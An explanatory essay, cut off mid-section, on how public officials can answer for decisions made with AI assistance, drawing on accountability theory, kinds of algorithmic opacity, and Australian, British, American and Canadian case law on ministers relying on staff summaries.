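# How public officials can answer for decisions made with the help of AI

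## What does it mean for an official to answer for an AI-assisted decision?

Public officials decide who receives a benefit, who may enter a country and who may hold a licence. Many now use material that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has prepared, such as a summary of the file, a risk score, a recommendation or a draft letter. A decision is AI-assisted when an official has the legal power to make it and uses an AI system's output in doing so.

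As of 2025, Public Law Project's register had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making in the United Kingdom, according to the organisation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, described two such tools in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers. The Home Office used one to grade visa applications by risk, and the grades significantly affected who got a visa. The Department for Work and Pensions used the other to choose which claims for universal credit, a welfare benefit, to investigate.

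Someone who is refused may ask how the official reached the decision. The official can usually say what she read and weighed, but she can rarely explain how an AI system computed a score. According to one argument, she can still answer for the decision, much as a minister answers for a decision that staff prepared. The UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises on ethics in public office, started from a similar position in its *Artificial Intelligence Seminar* (2024). It assumed that responsibility for an AI recommendation stays with the office holder, and asked participants how that should work in practice.

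### Accountability and its parts

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the word's frequent use as general praise for good government. The actor, which may be a single official or a whole agency, has "the obligation to explain and justify conduct" to the forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an ombudsman, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

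When a refused benefit claim goes to a tribunal, the office supplies the file and its reasons. The tribunal may ask, for example, why the official gave no weight to a doctor's letter, before it upholds or overturns the refusal. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates answering for a decision from merely handing over information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish.

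The definition excludes some things that people commonly call accountability, such as transparency and control in advance. A public register of algorithms may give a court or a journalist useful material, but it does not require anyone to appear and justify anything. A department that sets strict rules for a system before launch is controlling it in advance, whereas accountability concerns past conduct.

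It also leaves open who should appear. Many people contribute to a decision, and an outsider often cannot tell who did what, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Most public organisations deal with this through hierarchy, where the minister or agency head answers to the outside world for everyone below and questions the staff internally. AI involves more people, some of them outside government. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, includes those who collect and label data, those who design and test the model, and the suppliers of software components whose origin the user may not know.

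Lechterman also surveyed the rival meanings of accountability. In the forensic sense, it concerns who brought about a wrong and should answer for it. In the agent sense, it is what a person owes to whoever delegated a task to them. It can also mean a virtue, the settled readiness to accept scrutiny. People who use the word in different senses misunderstand each other. In his example, the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. An official could likewise satisfy her department while a claimant has had no usable answer. Some writers call the AI system itself accountable, since people can modify or delete it. That does not fit Bovens's definition, in which the actor is a person or an organisation.

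Lechterman's account implies two conditions. The parties must agree who must answer to whom, for what and by which standards, and whoever must answer must be able to do so. Where a statute gives the power to a named official, who must answer is largely settled on paper, but it can become less clear in practice. A participant in the Committee's seminar recalled that, in the dispute over the 2020 A-level (school-leaving) results, people put much of the blame on an algorithm, although those in charge had known what it would do and had chosen to use it. The second condition is harder to meet for AI-assisted decisions, because an official may accept that she must answer for a decision and still not know enough to do so.

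### Why officials give reasons

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons for official decisions, as Sales noted, although a statute may create one and courts will require reasons where fairness demands it. The case for giving reasons is that people use them to decide how to respond. A claimant who learns that she was refused because her savings exceed the limit may accept the decision. If she learns that the office lacked a payslip, she can send it. If she learns that the office counted her sister's income as hers, she can contest the decision on that ground.

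Reviewers use reasons differently. In judicial review, a court tests whether a public body acted lawfully, and it does not normally remake the decision. It checks for errors in the process, breaches of the legal limits on the power, and a result that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached. It also checks that the official considered everything the law makes relevant and nothing it excludes. A court can do little of this without knowing what the official considered.

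Giving reasons also has effects beyond the single case. Sales pointed to research linking people's acceptance of decisions to how fair they think the procedure was, and he warned that opaque tools leave fewer chances to find errors and improve later decisions. Muralidharan and Savulescu list further purposes that writers on AI ethics have claimed for transparency, including treating like cases alike and letting people plan how to avoid an adverse decision next time. These purposes can require different information. A person planning her next application needs to know what would change the result, which may be more than a court needs to find the refusal lawful.

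### What part the person plays

An automated decision is one in which no person plays a meaningful part. For example, a camera reads a number plate, a computer finds no matching payment and issues a penalty notice, and nobody looks at the case.

With a human in the loop, a person must act on each case before the system's output takes effect. For example, a licensing officer receives a recommendation to refuse a taxi licence, reads the application, and decides whether to sign the refusal. Lechterman describes this person as receiving advice and being responsible for whether and how to act on it.

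Monitoring, or having a human "on the loop", is a looser form of oversight. For example, a system renews parking permits by itself while a supervisor watches the totals and can stop the run. She may answer for keeping the system in service, but she did not decide any particular renewal. This difference can matter legally. In Sales's view, using AI to help an active decision-maker may raise no significant issue about the public body's power to decide that way. Where people stay out of individual cases, a challenger may argue that the nature of the decision has changed and that the public body lacks the power to make it that way.

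The job title does not show which arrangement is in place. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) summarises a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority. One of the myths is that human supervision means a decision is not automated. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the EU's data protection rules, equates a decision based "solely" on automated processing with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. An officer who signs whatever appears on the screen may therefore have a supervisory role on paper without meaningfully intervening in the decision.

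Official sources use "automated decision-making" in different senses. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) applies the term even to technology that only assists a decision, and Sales also used it broadly. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI and Shoosmiths, explains that the UK's data protection regulation applies more narrowly, to decisions based solely on automated processing. The guide also notes that automated decisions need not involve AI. Readers should check which sense a document uses before applying its rules to a case where an official made the decision.

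### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque to an official when she cannot see how it arrives at its output. Sales gave three possible causes, a division that the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) credits to a paper by Jenna Burrell.

The simplest kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy, when a supplier hides how its product works to protect its intellectual property. Lechterman's example is a sentencing tool whose criteria American judges did not understand, partly because the method was proprietary. In principle, disclosure removes this opacity. A court can restrict sensitive material to a small group under a confidentiality order, and a department can negotiate access before it buys. Participants in the Committee's seminar raised the idea that government should refuse to buy what a supplier cannot explain.

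Opacity can also come from a lack of technical literacy. The code may be open to inspection, but the official, the claimant and the judge cannot read it. Training helps, and so does expert evidence, which Sales expects courts to admit more readily. But Lechterman reports that when Reddit published code showing how its content moderation worked, even prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

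Intrinsic complexity is the third cause. In older statistical models, people choose the variables and can see how much each one contributes. A learning algorithm finds its own patterns in the data, and its results do not come with weights attached to named factors. The most advanced systems adjust countless internal settings during training, and the meaning of those settings may be practically unknowable even to the engineers who built the system. A better contract or a training course does not remove this complexity. The three causes can also occur together, so an office that has obtained the code may have dealt with only the first.

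### Explaining a model and explaining a decision

Suppose a caseworker refuses a disability benefit claim after an AI system summarised ninety pages of medical evidence for her and rated the claim as weak. When the claimant asks, "How did you reach this?", they could be asking for either of two explanations.

One question is how the system produced that summary and that rating. An answer would refer to the training data, the input, and the features of the input that affected the result. The other question is how the caseworker reached her decision. She would need to explain what she asked the system to do, which documents it was given, whether she opened the originals, and what she made of a consultant's letter that supported the opposite conclusion. She would also need to say whether she treated a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful payment.

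An engineer might be able to explain exactly how the model calculated the rating without knowing whether the caseworker ever opened the file, and the caseworker might give a complete and honest account of what she did without being able to explain the rating. Much of the debate about "explainable AI" is about the model, but a tribunal hearing the claimant's appeal is mainly concerned with the decision.

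This separation no longer holds if the caseworker refuses every claim with a low rating. The rating is then the reason for the refusal, and she cannot explain the decision without explaining the model. The more the model's output determines the result, the less the claimant can learn from an account of the surrounding steps.

Human advisers are opaque too, and participants in the Committee's seminar observed that much public decision-making is already hard to see into. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes several researchers' argument that human and machine decision-making are equally opaque, and that because people accept simplified reasons from humans without a full causal account, they should accept such reasons from AI too. Peters disputes that the two are equally opaque.

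### The argument in four premises

The case for saying that an official can answer for an AI-assisted decision runs as follows.

1. Accountability requires an official to answer for the process and the values behind a decision.
2. An official can know the process and the values without tracing an adviser's internal deliberation.
3. In public law, courts already accept this for human advisers.
4. Officials can bring AI advice under equivalent conditions.

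An official can therefore answer for an AI-assisted decision, under those conditions, without having seen every step inside the system. "Process" here means the question, the material considered, the steps taken and the people who took them. "Values" means the aims and the weight given to competing considerations, including which kind of error is worse. "Internal deliberation" means the steps the adviser, human or machine, took to reach the advice.

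As worded, premise 1 makes process and values necessary, but the conclusion follows only if they are also sufficient, so that a forum has no proper question left once the official has answered for both. Judicial review fits this stronger premise well, since courts look mainly at how the official decided and within what limits. For a claimant who wants to know which fact led to the refusal of her claim, the premise holds only if "process" includes the facts that influenced the advice. It may also have to include facts about the tool. Sales would have courts examine whether the official considered how the system's inputs relate to the purpose of the decision and how accurately the system performs in live use.

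Premise 2 is true only if everything that matters about process is visible from outside the adviser and no important value judgement is hidden in the advice. Values can enter a system early. A fraud detector set to miss almost nobody will flag many honest claimants, and whoever chose that setting decided which error is worse. That person is often not the official handling the case. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) models this split, with a strategic decision-maker who introduces the system to serve broad goals and a practical decision-maker who oversees its recommendations. Premise 2 then requires the practical decision-maker to learn what the strategic one chose and to be free to depart from it in a particular case.

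Premise 3 is a claim about law, so it needs support from judgments in which a minister lawfully relied on advice without seeing everything behind it, and from some statement of where that permission ends. The political convention that ministers take the blame for their departments can't replace this legal support, because a minister may answer fully to Parliament for a decision that a court then quashes. The reason courts allow such reliance also matters. If they allow it because advisers are public servants with duties of their own, the premise could be true and still offer little support for relying on AI.

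Premise 4 therefore needs a list of the conditions that make reliance on human advice acceptable, and a workable counterpart to each for AI. In a public consultation, for example, the law firm Pinsent Masons says that officials need not read every one of thousands of responses, but if they rely on an AI summary they must take care that it is fair and gives the main points enough prominence. Someone must be able to check this. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, from the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes how people who cannot evaluate a suggestion fall back on intuition or a rule of thumb. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) adds that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design, and that high-risk uses need more formal arrangements than low-risk ones.

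The equivalence also needs an argument, because the courts have had little occasion to rule on it. Local Government Lawyer quotes the Law Commission of England and Wales as saying that public law developed to hold human officials, not automated systems, to account, and Notice & Comment reports that very few British disputes over AI in administration have reached a full judgment. Premise 4 is only that officials can meet the conditions. We would need evidence about how officials behave to know whether a busy benefits office does meet them on an ordinary day.

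## Must a decision-maker have seen everything the advisers considered?

Legislation gives ministers far more decisions than they could prepare alone, so courts have long had to decide how much of the work others may do. A decision-maker generally need not have seen everything the advisers saw, but the decision may be unlawful if the advisers left out something important. The strength of Premise 3, that courts already accept reliance on human advisers, depends on the conditions under which courts have allowed it.

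*Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making* (Boughey, 2024) describes three ways for a minister to share the work of making decisions. Where legislation permits, the minister can formally delegate a power to a civil servant, who then decides in her own name. Under the Carltona doctrine, a civil servant decides on the minister's behalf. The minister can also decide personally after reading the department's summary. An official who takes advice and then decides for herself is in much the same position as the minister who reads a summary, so the cases on summaries matter most to premise 3.

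### Decisions in the minister's name

In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant, rather than the minister, had made the decision. The English Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them" (quoted in Daly 2020, *Escape from Carltona*). The civil servant's decision was therefore constitutionally the minister's own, and the minister would answer for it in Parliament. He would also have to answer there if he gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

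Legislation can displace the doctrine. In the 1970s the British government held Gerry Adams, later a prominent Irish politician, without trial as a suspected terrorist, and he was twice convicted of trying to escape. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions because a junior minister had authorised Adams's detention. The law required the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland to make that decision personally, although a junior minister could sign the order. Lord Kerr also gave weight to the seriousness of detaining someone indefinitely, and he saw no sign that deciding each case would have overburdened the Secretary of State. In Daly's view, earlier cases had implied, and this judgment made explicit, that the more a decision affects an individual, the more likely the minister must take it personally.

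Carltona settles whose decision it is, but it is less useful when officials make a decision themselves without having seen the material the advice was based on.

### What the department knows

*Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1981) comes closer to that situation. Objectors to two planned motorways wanted to question the department's method of forecasting traffic, and the inspector at the public inquiry refused to let them. After the inquiry closed, the department revised the method. The House of Lords held that the minister could take his department's advice on such matters without reopening the inquiry. Lord Diplock said that Parliament had given the power to the holder of an office, not to an individual working alone. The civil servants' collective knowledge and expertise "is to be treated as the minister's own knowledge, his own expertise".

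*Bushell* gives premise 3 some support where the advice is technical, because few ministers could have reworked a traffic forecast. Read literally, Lord Diplock's words would also treat a minister as knowing facts that nobody had told him. But in *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a minister has taken a fact into account merely because someone in the department knew it.

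Attribution can also count against the minister. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), a case about a cancelled visa, the High Court of Australia endorsed Lord Diplock's passage and concluded from it that the department's mistakes are also the minister's.

### Summaries with something missing

The Australian case of *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986) shows how an omission from a minister's brief can undo a decision. A land commissioner had recommended a grant of land to Aboriginal owners. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, told earlier ministers that the commissioner's report misunderstood how the grant would affect its uranium deposit. The department left this out of its brief to the minister who eventually decided. The High Court held that he had failed to consider information he was bound to consider.

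Nobody expected the minister to read all the papers. Chief Justice Gibbs thought it reasonable for him to rely on a departmental summary, and saw no ground for complaint if the summary omitted something insignificant. Justice Brennan said that analysing and summarising were part of a department's job, and accepted that a minister's understanding of a case would depend largely on the department's. But if the department fails to mention a fact that the minister had to consider, "his ignorance of the facts does not protect the decision", so he could lose in court even if he had read everything he was given.

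The minister's lawyers argued that staff could decide what weight, if any, a fact deserved. Justice Mason rejected this because the minister had to exercise the power himself unless he formally delegated it. Staff may therefore shorten the material, but they may not silently decide a point that the law leaves to the minister.

Decision-makers cannot always easily tell which material they must see themselves and which staff may summarise, as *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) showed. The statute required a minister to consider a report on an Aboriginal heritage site and any representations attached to it. More than 400 representations arrived the day before he signed a declaration protecting the site. An adviser assured him that the report reflected them, although she had not read them all. On appeal, the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court held that he had not considered the representations.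 Chief Justice Black accepted that staff could sort them and summarise some, but said the minister needed to see those that made their point with photographs.

In Tickner, Justice Kiefel made two statements that are hard to reconcile, both of which appear in the Federal Court of Australia's *McQueen v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2022). She said that a "mere summary" would not be enough, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the representations. She also said that he did not have to read each representation himself, so long as his staff gave him a full account of what was in them. The McQueen litigation was largely about which of these statements was right.

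### The visa of Joseph McQueen

Joseph McQueen, a United States citizen with a partner and children in Australia, went to prison there in 2019 for drug offences. His sentence was long enough that the Migration Act required his visa to be cancelled. He asked the minister to revoke the cancellation, which the Act allows if there is "another reason" to do so. In June 2020 he finished his sentence and went into immigration detention. Six months later an adviser in the minister's office asked the department to prepare the case for a decision.

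The department put together a ring binder containing a 13-page submission summarising McQueen's representations, a 15-page draft statement of reasons for refusing him, and 213 pages of attachments. The attachments included his handwritten request, letters from his partner and children, medical information, and a parole board's finding that he would not pose an unacceptable risk to the community. The first page listed options for the minister to circle, and stickers showed him where to sign.

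The minister received the binder in Canberra at about 10 am on 13 April 2021. By his account, he made the decision at home in Sydney at about 4.20 pm the next day. He circled "not revoke" and signed the draft reasons without changing them. To prove the decision in court, he produced a photograph of the binder open on someone's lap, with part of a car's steering wheel in view.

Justice Colvin heard the case first, in the Federal Court of Australia. McQueen argued that the staff had made the decision and the minister had only signed it. The judge disagreed, finding that the minister had decided for himself, had read the draft reasons, and had satisfied himself that they matched his own. He also found that the minister had had enough time. The judge had read the attachments himself and thought that proper consideration would take at least an hour. In an earlier visa case, *Carrascalao* (2017),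 a minister had spent at most 43 minutes on two people's files, and the court found that too short.

McQueen won on another point. Justice Colvin found that the minister had read only the submission and the draft reasons. The department had presented its summary as something he could act on and had never indicated that he needed to read the attachments, and neither he nor his staff gave evidence. In the judge's view, the minister could take facts and technical information from the department, but he had to do all the deliberating himself, which meant reading the representations, because a summary would tend to lose their detail and nuance.

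The minister appealed and lost again. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2022), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia called the representations an exercise in persuasion by someone against whom the odds were already stacked. McQueen's liberty and family life were at stake. The minister could have left the case to a delegate, and if the delegate had refused, McQueen could have sought merits review, in which a tribunal decides the case afresh. By deciding personally, the minister removed that chance, and McQueen could no longer add to his representations or explain them. As one example of what the summary had lost, the judges cited McQueen's handwritten answer that reoffending would risk destroying his life and his children's lives. A minister who saw that answer in McQueen's own writing might have formed a different impression of him.

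### The High Court's answer

All seven judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed with the courts below. Five of them, in a joint judgment, held that the Act allowed either the minister or a delegate to decide but did not prescribe how the minister should inform himself. He could rely on a summary alone if it was accurate and contained "a full account of the essential content". The importance of the decision and the loss of merits review did not change this, because neither meant that he had to learn of the representations in a particular way. The judges also pointed to a weakness in the position of the Full Court, which had accepted that the minister did not need to read every word but had never made clear how much reading would be enough.

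McQueen also argued, in the *Respondent's submissions* (2023) to the High Court of Australia, that the minister had not challenged Justice Colvin's finding that the summary could not convey the "full sense and content" of the representations. The five judges read Colvin's statement as a description of the department's work that would fit any summary, not as a finding of fact. McQueen had not identified any error in the summary or any representation missing from it. They considered the handwriting, the colour of his language and the further detail about his children to be elaboration.

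Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones reached the same result separately. They put the burden on the person challenging the decision to identify what the minister had missed, and to show that it was important enough to mean he had not considered the representations at all. Differences in wording, tone or emotional impact would not be enough in a case like this. They added that Carltona had no bearing on the outcome, because a civil servant who prepares a summary is not exercising the minister's power and so is not acting in his place.

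The permission has limits, which the High Court of Australia took largely from the earlier cases:

- Parliament can require a minister, expressly or by implication, to read particular documents.
- If the department asks the minister to look at a document, he must at least consider whether to do so.
- Some material does not survive being summarised. A photograph may be an example, and so may an argument that would lose its force.
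- A summary that is inaccurate, or that omits something the minister was bound to consider, can make the decision unlawful.

The attachments were in the binder, and the submission cited the pages where particular representations appeared, so the minister could have checked the summary at any point. McQueen is therefore good authority that a decision-maker need not read the source material, but weaker authority for relying on advice when the decision-maker cannot consult its sources.

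The case poses a further difficulty for arguments about accountability. The reasons that the minister signed stated that he had considered McQueen's representations and supporting documents. By the time the case reached the High Court, he no longer disputed that he had read only the summary and the draft. The judges declined to accept the statement as accurate, but the decision stood. A decision can evidently be lawful even when the official account of the process is wrong. An official answering for her process, in Bovens's sense of accountability, would have to say that she read the summary and did not open the attachments.

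Boughey regards the judgment as a fairly routine restatement of settled law, but she points out that the law lets ministers rely on departmental summaries because the people who write them are supposed to be expert, impartial and independent. She cites three Australian inquiries that found some public servants too eager to please. One was the royal commission on Robodebt, a disastrous scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. It found that a failure to give frank advice had helped the scheme to start and continue. If staff write what they think the minister wants to read, the summary may be unreliable in ways that the minister has no reason to notice.

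### Preparing a case and deciding it

A year before McQueen, the same court set a firm limit in *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), as Administrative Law Matters' *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* explains. The Migration Act allowed only the minister to replace a tribunal's ruling with one more favourable to the applicant, if he thought this was in the public interest. He had no duty to consider any particular request. His guidelines required staff to close requests that they judged to show no unique or exceptional circumstances, without sending them to him.

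A majority of the High Court held that this was unlawful because the staff were making the judgment about the public interest that Parliament had reserved for the minister. He could have given them objective criteria for sorting the requests. Justice Steward dissented and saw the guidelines as a sensible way to process many requests.

The decision in McQueen stood because the case reached the minister with both outcomes open and he chose between them, even though he adopted word for word the reasons his staff had drafted for a refusal. Adopting those reasons may look like giving up more of the decision than using a sorting rule, but in Davis the applicants' requests never reached the minister.

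### The American rule and its shield

American law began with a stricter-sounding rule. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), businesses that traded livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum charges the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. The statute entitled them to a "full hearing", but they alleged that the Secretary had neither read the evidence nor heard or read their arguments, and had learned about the case only by talking to his staff. The US Supreme Court held that the Secretary's order would be invalid if the allegations were true because, as Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear".

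He accepted that an examiner could take the evidence and competent staff could sift and analyse it, so the Secretary did not have to sit through the hearing. But the person who made the findings had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified them. In practice this is fairly close to Peko-Wallsend, although it emphasises the evidence itself more than a summary of it.

The dispute returned to the Supreme Court several times. Before the court's 1941 decision in *United States v Morgan*, the livestock businesses' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened. Courts do not question a judge about how she reached a judgment, and they owe administrators the same respect.

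LSU Law's *Agency Head*, a short guide to American administrative law, combines the two rules. An agency head must know the major issues and consider them herself, but she need not read the whole record or write the decision. A court cannot normally call her to testify about whether she made the decision properly. The guide adds that the requirement that she decide personally is strongest when an agency judges a dispute between opposing parties and weakest when it makes general rules after public comment.

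This leaves a gap, since a duty to consider the evidence is worth little if nobody can ask whether the decision-maker performed it. The Supreme Court dealt with part of the problem in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a highway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. The law allowed this funding only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative. The government later offered sworn statements prepared for the litigation, which the court dismissed as post hoc rationalisations, or reasons composed after the event. It sent the case back for review on the material before the Secretary when he decided.

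The court also said that if the decision-maker made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before judges may question her. If she made none, questioning her may be the only way to review the decision. Officials therefore have a practical reason to record their findings when they decide, because doing so can spare them a cross-examination later.

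Australian courts are less protective of decision-makers. In McQueen's case, the Federal Court of Australia allowed some written questions to the minister about how he had made the decision. The judge inferred, partly from the minister's silence on other points, that the minister had not read the attachments.

The 1941 Morgan case gives premise 3 only limited support. It protects a decision-maker's thinking from examination by a court, but it does not establish that she may be ignorant of how her advisers reached their conclusions. The 1936 case required her to appraise the evidence behind those conclusions.

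### Deliberative secrecy in Canada

Canadian courts have more explicitly separated the process of a decision from the thinking behind it. *Consolidated-Bathurst* (1990) concerned a complaint to the Ontario Labour Relations Board that an employer had concealed a plant closure while bargaining with a union. Three board members heard the case. Before issuing their decision, they discussed a draft at a meeting of the full board, which included members who had not heard the evidence.

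A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada allowed such meetings as a way of keeping the board's decisions consistent. Those attending could discuss only law and policy, and had to accept the facts as the three members had found them. Colleagues could influence the three members but not compel them, since the members had to remain free to decide as they thought right. The parties also needed a chance to respond to any new argument.

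In *Tremblay* (1992), the Supreme Court set aside a Quebec commission's decision because of how the commission had reached it. A welfare recipient wanted the cost of bandages and dressings refunded, and the two people who heard her appeal drafted a decision in her favour. The commission's president disagreed, and the commission's members met to discuss the draft. Most of the members opposed it, and one of the two people who had heard the appeal changed sides. The president then broke the tie by ruling against her. The court found that the president could bring a case before such a meeting even if the people hearing it had not asked for one, and that the votes and minutes added to the pressure on them. It also found that the president could not appear impartial when he broke the tie, because he had already stated his view.

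The commission had tried to stop its secretary from answering questions about its consultations by invoking deliberative secrecy, the rule that protects decision-makers' private discussions. The Supreme Court said that secrecy remains the rule but gives way when a litigant has valid reasons to believe that the process breached natural justice, the basic requirements of a fair procedure. It also noted that the questions were about the commission's formal consultation procedure, not what the members thought of the case.

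Tremblay is perhaps the best support for premise 3 in any of the cases. The court found the decision unfair by examining who had taken part, in what order and under what pressure, without learning how anyone had reasoned. But the reasoning that stayed private was mostly that of the decision-makers and their colleagues. The case does not settle how much of the reasoning behind a technical report the members would have needed to understand if they had relied on one.

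### Conditions that the cases share

No court has drawn up a single list, and the cases concern different statutes in different countries. Four conditions nonetheless recur.

| Condition | Main support | A case where it was not met |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is accurate | McQueen: a minister may read the summary alone if it is accurate and gives the essential content | Tickner: an adviser vouched for representations that she had not read in full |
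| It omits no material consideration | Peko-Wallsend: the minister's ignorance of a fact he had to consider does not save the decision | Peko-Wallsend: the brief left out the company's correction |
| The person with the power keeps the judgment | Morgan (1936) and Consolidated-Bathurst: others may analyse and discuss, but the decision-maker must weigh the case and remain free | Davis: staff closed requests by applying the minister's own test. Tremblay: the procedure put pressure on the people hearing the case |
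| A named person answers for the decision | Carltona: the minister answers to Parliament for what civil servants decide | Adams: a junior minister took a decision that the law assigned to the Secretary of State |

Support for these conditions is uneven. Those on accuracy and omission come mainly from Australian cases about summaries, while the North American cases deal more with who weighed the evidence and how freely. The fourth condition rests more on constitutional theory than on anything a court enforces, because judges can quash a decision but cannot make a minister give a good account of it to Parliament. Naming a senior person as the decision-maker may even leave the individual affected worse off, as it did for McQueen, who could have gone to a tribunal if a delegate had refused him.

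None of the four conditions requires the decision-maker to retrace how the advisers chose what to include. The cases support this part of premise 3 most clearly. But the conditions do assume that someone can find out afterwards whether the advisers chose badly. In Tickner, lawyers exposed the gap in the adviser's reading when they cross-examined her.

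## Does the rule for human advisers carry over to machines?

Lawyers cannot cross-examine an AI system as they did the adviser in Tickner. Testing Premise 4, that officials can subject AI advice to equivalent conditions, therefore requires comparing staff and software more closely. Premise 1 also needs testing, because an official may know the process and the values behind a decision without knowing why the system made its recommendation.

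### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argued that many proposals for explainable AI hold algorithms to a standard that no human decision-maker meets. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee said that no system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be used unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and his co-authors supported a right to an explanation but objected to the assumption that the best explanation describes a system's inner workings.

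The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels of explanation. A physical explanation describes what something is made of, a design explanation describes how its parts work together, and an intentional explanation refers to beliefs and aims. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, that explanation is intentional, and people accept it without asking about her neurons. Officials give the same kind of reasons. A judge may say that she gave more weight to a defendant's record than to his remorse, but she can't say how her brain arrived at those weights. On this view, a machine's output needs a comparable explanation, one that gives the factors that counted and roughly how much, or what would have changed the result.

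Psychologists have shown that people may know little about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

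In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but in a few trials he used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. The volunteers detected only about a quarter of these switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the face they had rejected.

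These were quick choices with nothing at stake. When an official applies a rule, such as a legal limit on a claimant's savings, a colleague can check her decision against the same papers. The findings are more troubling for matters of impression, such as whether a witness is believable, where appeal courts seldom interfere. Zerilli and his co-authors also cited a research review that found prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

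All this supports premise 2 in one respect, since courts have evidently managed without access to anyone's internal deliberation. But it also counts against relying on an official's memory of why she followed a recommendation, because she may sincerely give a reason that played no part in her decision. Her notes from the time and the documents she opened are better evidence.

Zerilli and his co-authors considered several grounds for treating machines more strictly than people. One was the scale of machine decisions. They replied that a supreme court's ruling also binds millions of people, and that higher stakes call for more transparency whether a person or a machine decides. Another was that nobody can punish an algorithm. They replied that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. But they accepted that a stricter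 standard would probably be right if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in a 2022 reply. They argued that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, and they discussed the implications for uses such as automated transport. Both sides accept that the right standard can vary with the use, so they are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Peters rejects the premise that people and machines are equally opaque.

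Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives a different reply, based on what explanations are for. He accepts that people explain themselves imperfectly, but points out that others can still judge their explanations. A claimant might agree with every fact in her file but dispute what the office concluded from them. She can't do that if she has only a score. Buijsman would require an explanation of the decision, not of the AI system. He accepts opaque AI where the decision-maker can explain the decision without referring to the AI, as when software suggests which medical tests to run and a doctor bases the diagnosis on the test results. He advises against arrangements in which people mainly check a system's outputs.

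Holding people and machines to the same standard would not justify relying on a score alone. A manager who received a colleague's memo that said only "refuse" or "31 out of 100" would send it back and ask why. The argument against a double standard therefore supports premise 4 only for systems whose outputs come with the kind of reasons a colleague would give.

### Can an official be responsible without knowing the reasons?

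Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the most direct objection to premise 1. They want a person in the loop for many serious decisions, partly because people take more care when they risk blame and partly because someone who is wronged should have somebody to hold responsible. But they argue that the person in the loop often cannot bear that responsibility without an explanation of the system's recommendation.

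They rely on what philosophers call the epistemic condition. A person is directly responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the description that matters. Suppose someone turns on a light and, through a chain of events nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes a neighbour. She knew she was turning on a light but could not have known she was electrocuting anyone, so she is not to blame for the electrocution.

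Their main example is Herbert, a personnel manager who uses a system to help choose a new manager. The system is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it and Herbert reasonably believes it is fair. The system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, and Herbert rejects her. He knows he is rejecting April, but he can't know that he is discriminating against her. If he had seen that the recommendation depended on her college, her hobbies and her postcode, he might have become suspicious.

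In a second version, Herbert reads the applications first and puts April in his top three, but the system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased, or it may have found something Herbert missed, for example that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues regard either choice as arbitrary. They conclude that the advice is of little use when he and the system agree, and that the lack of an explanation can undermine his responsibility when they disagree.

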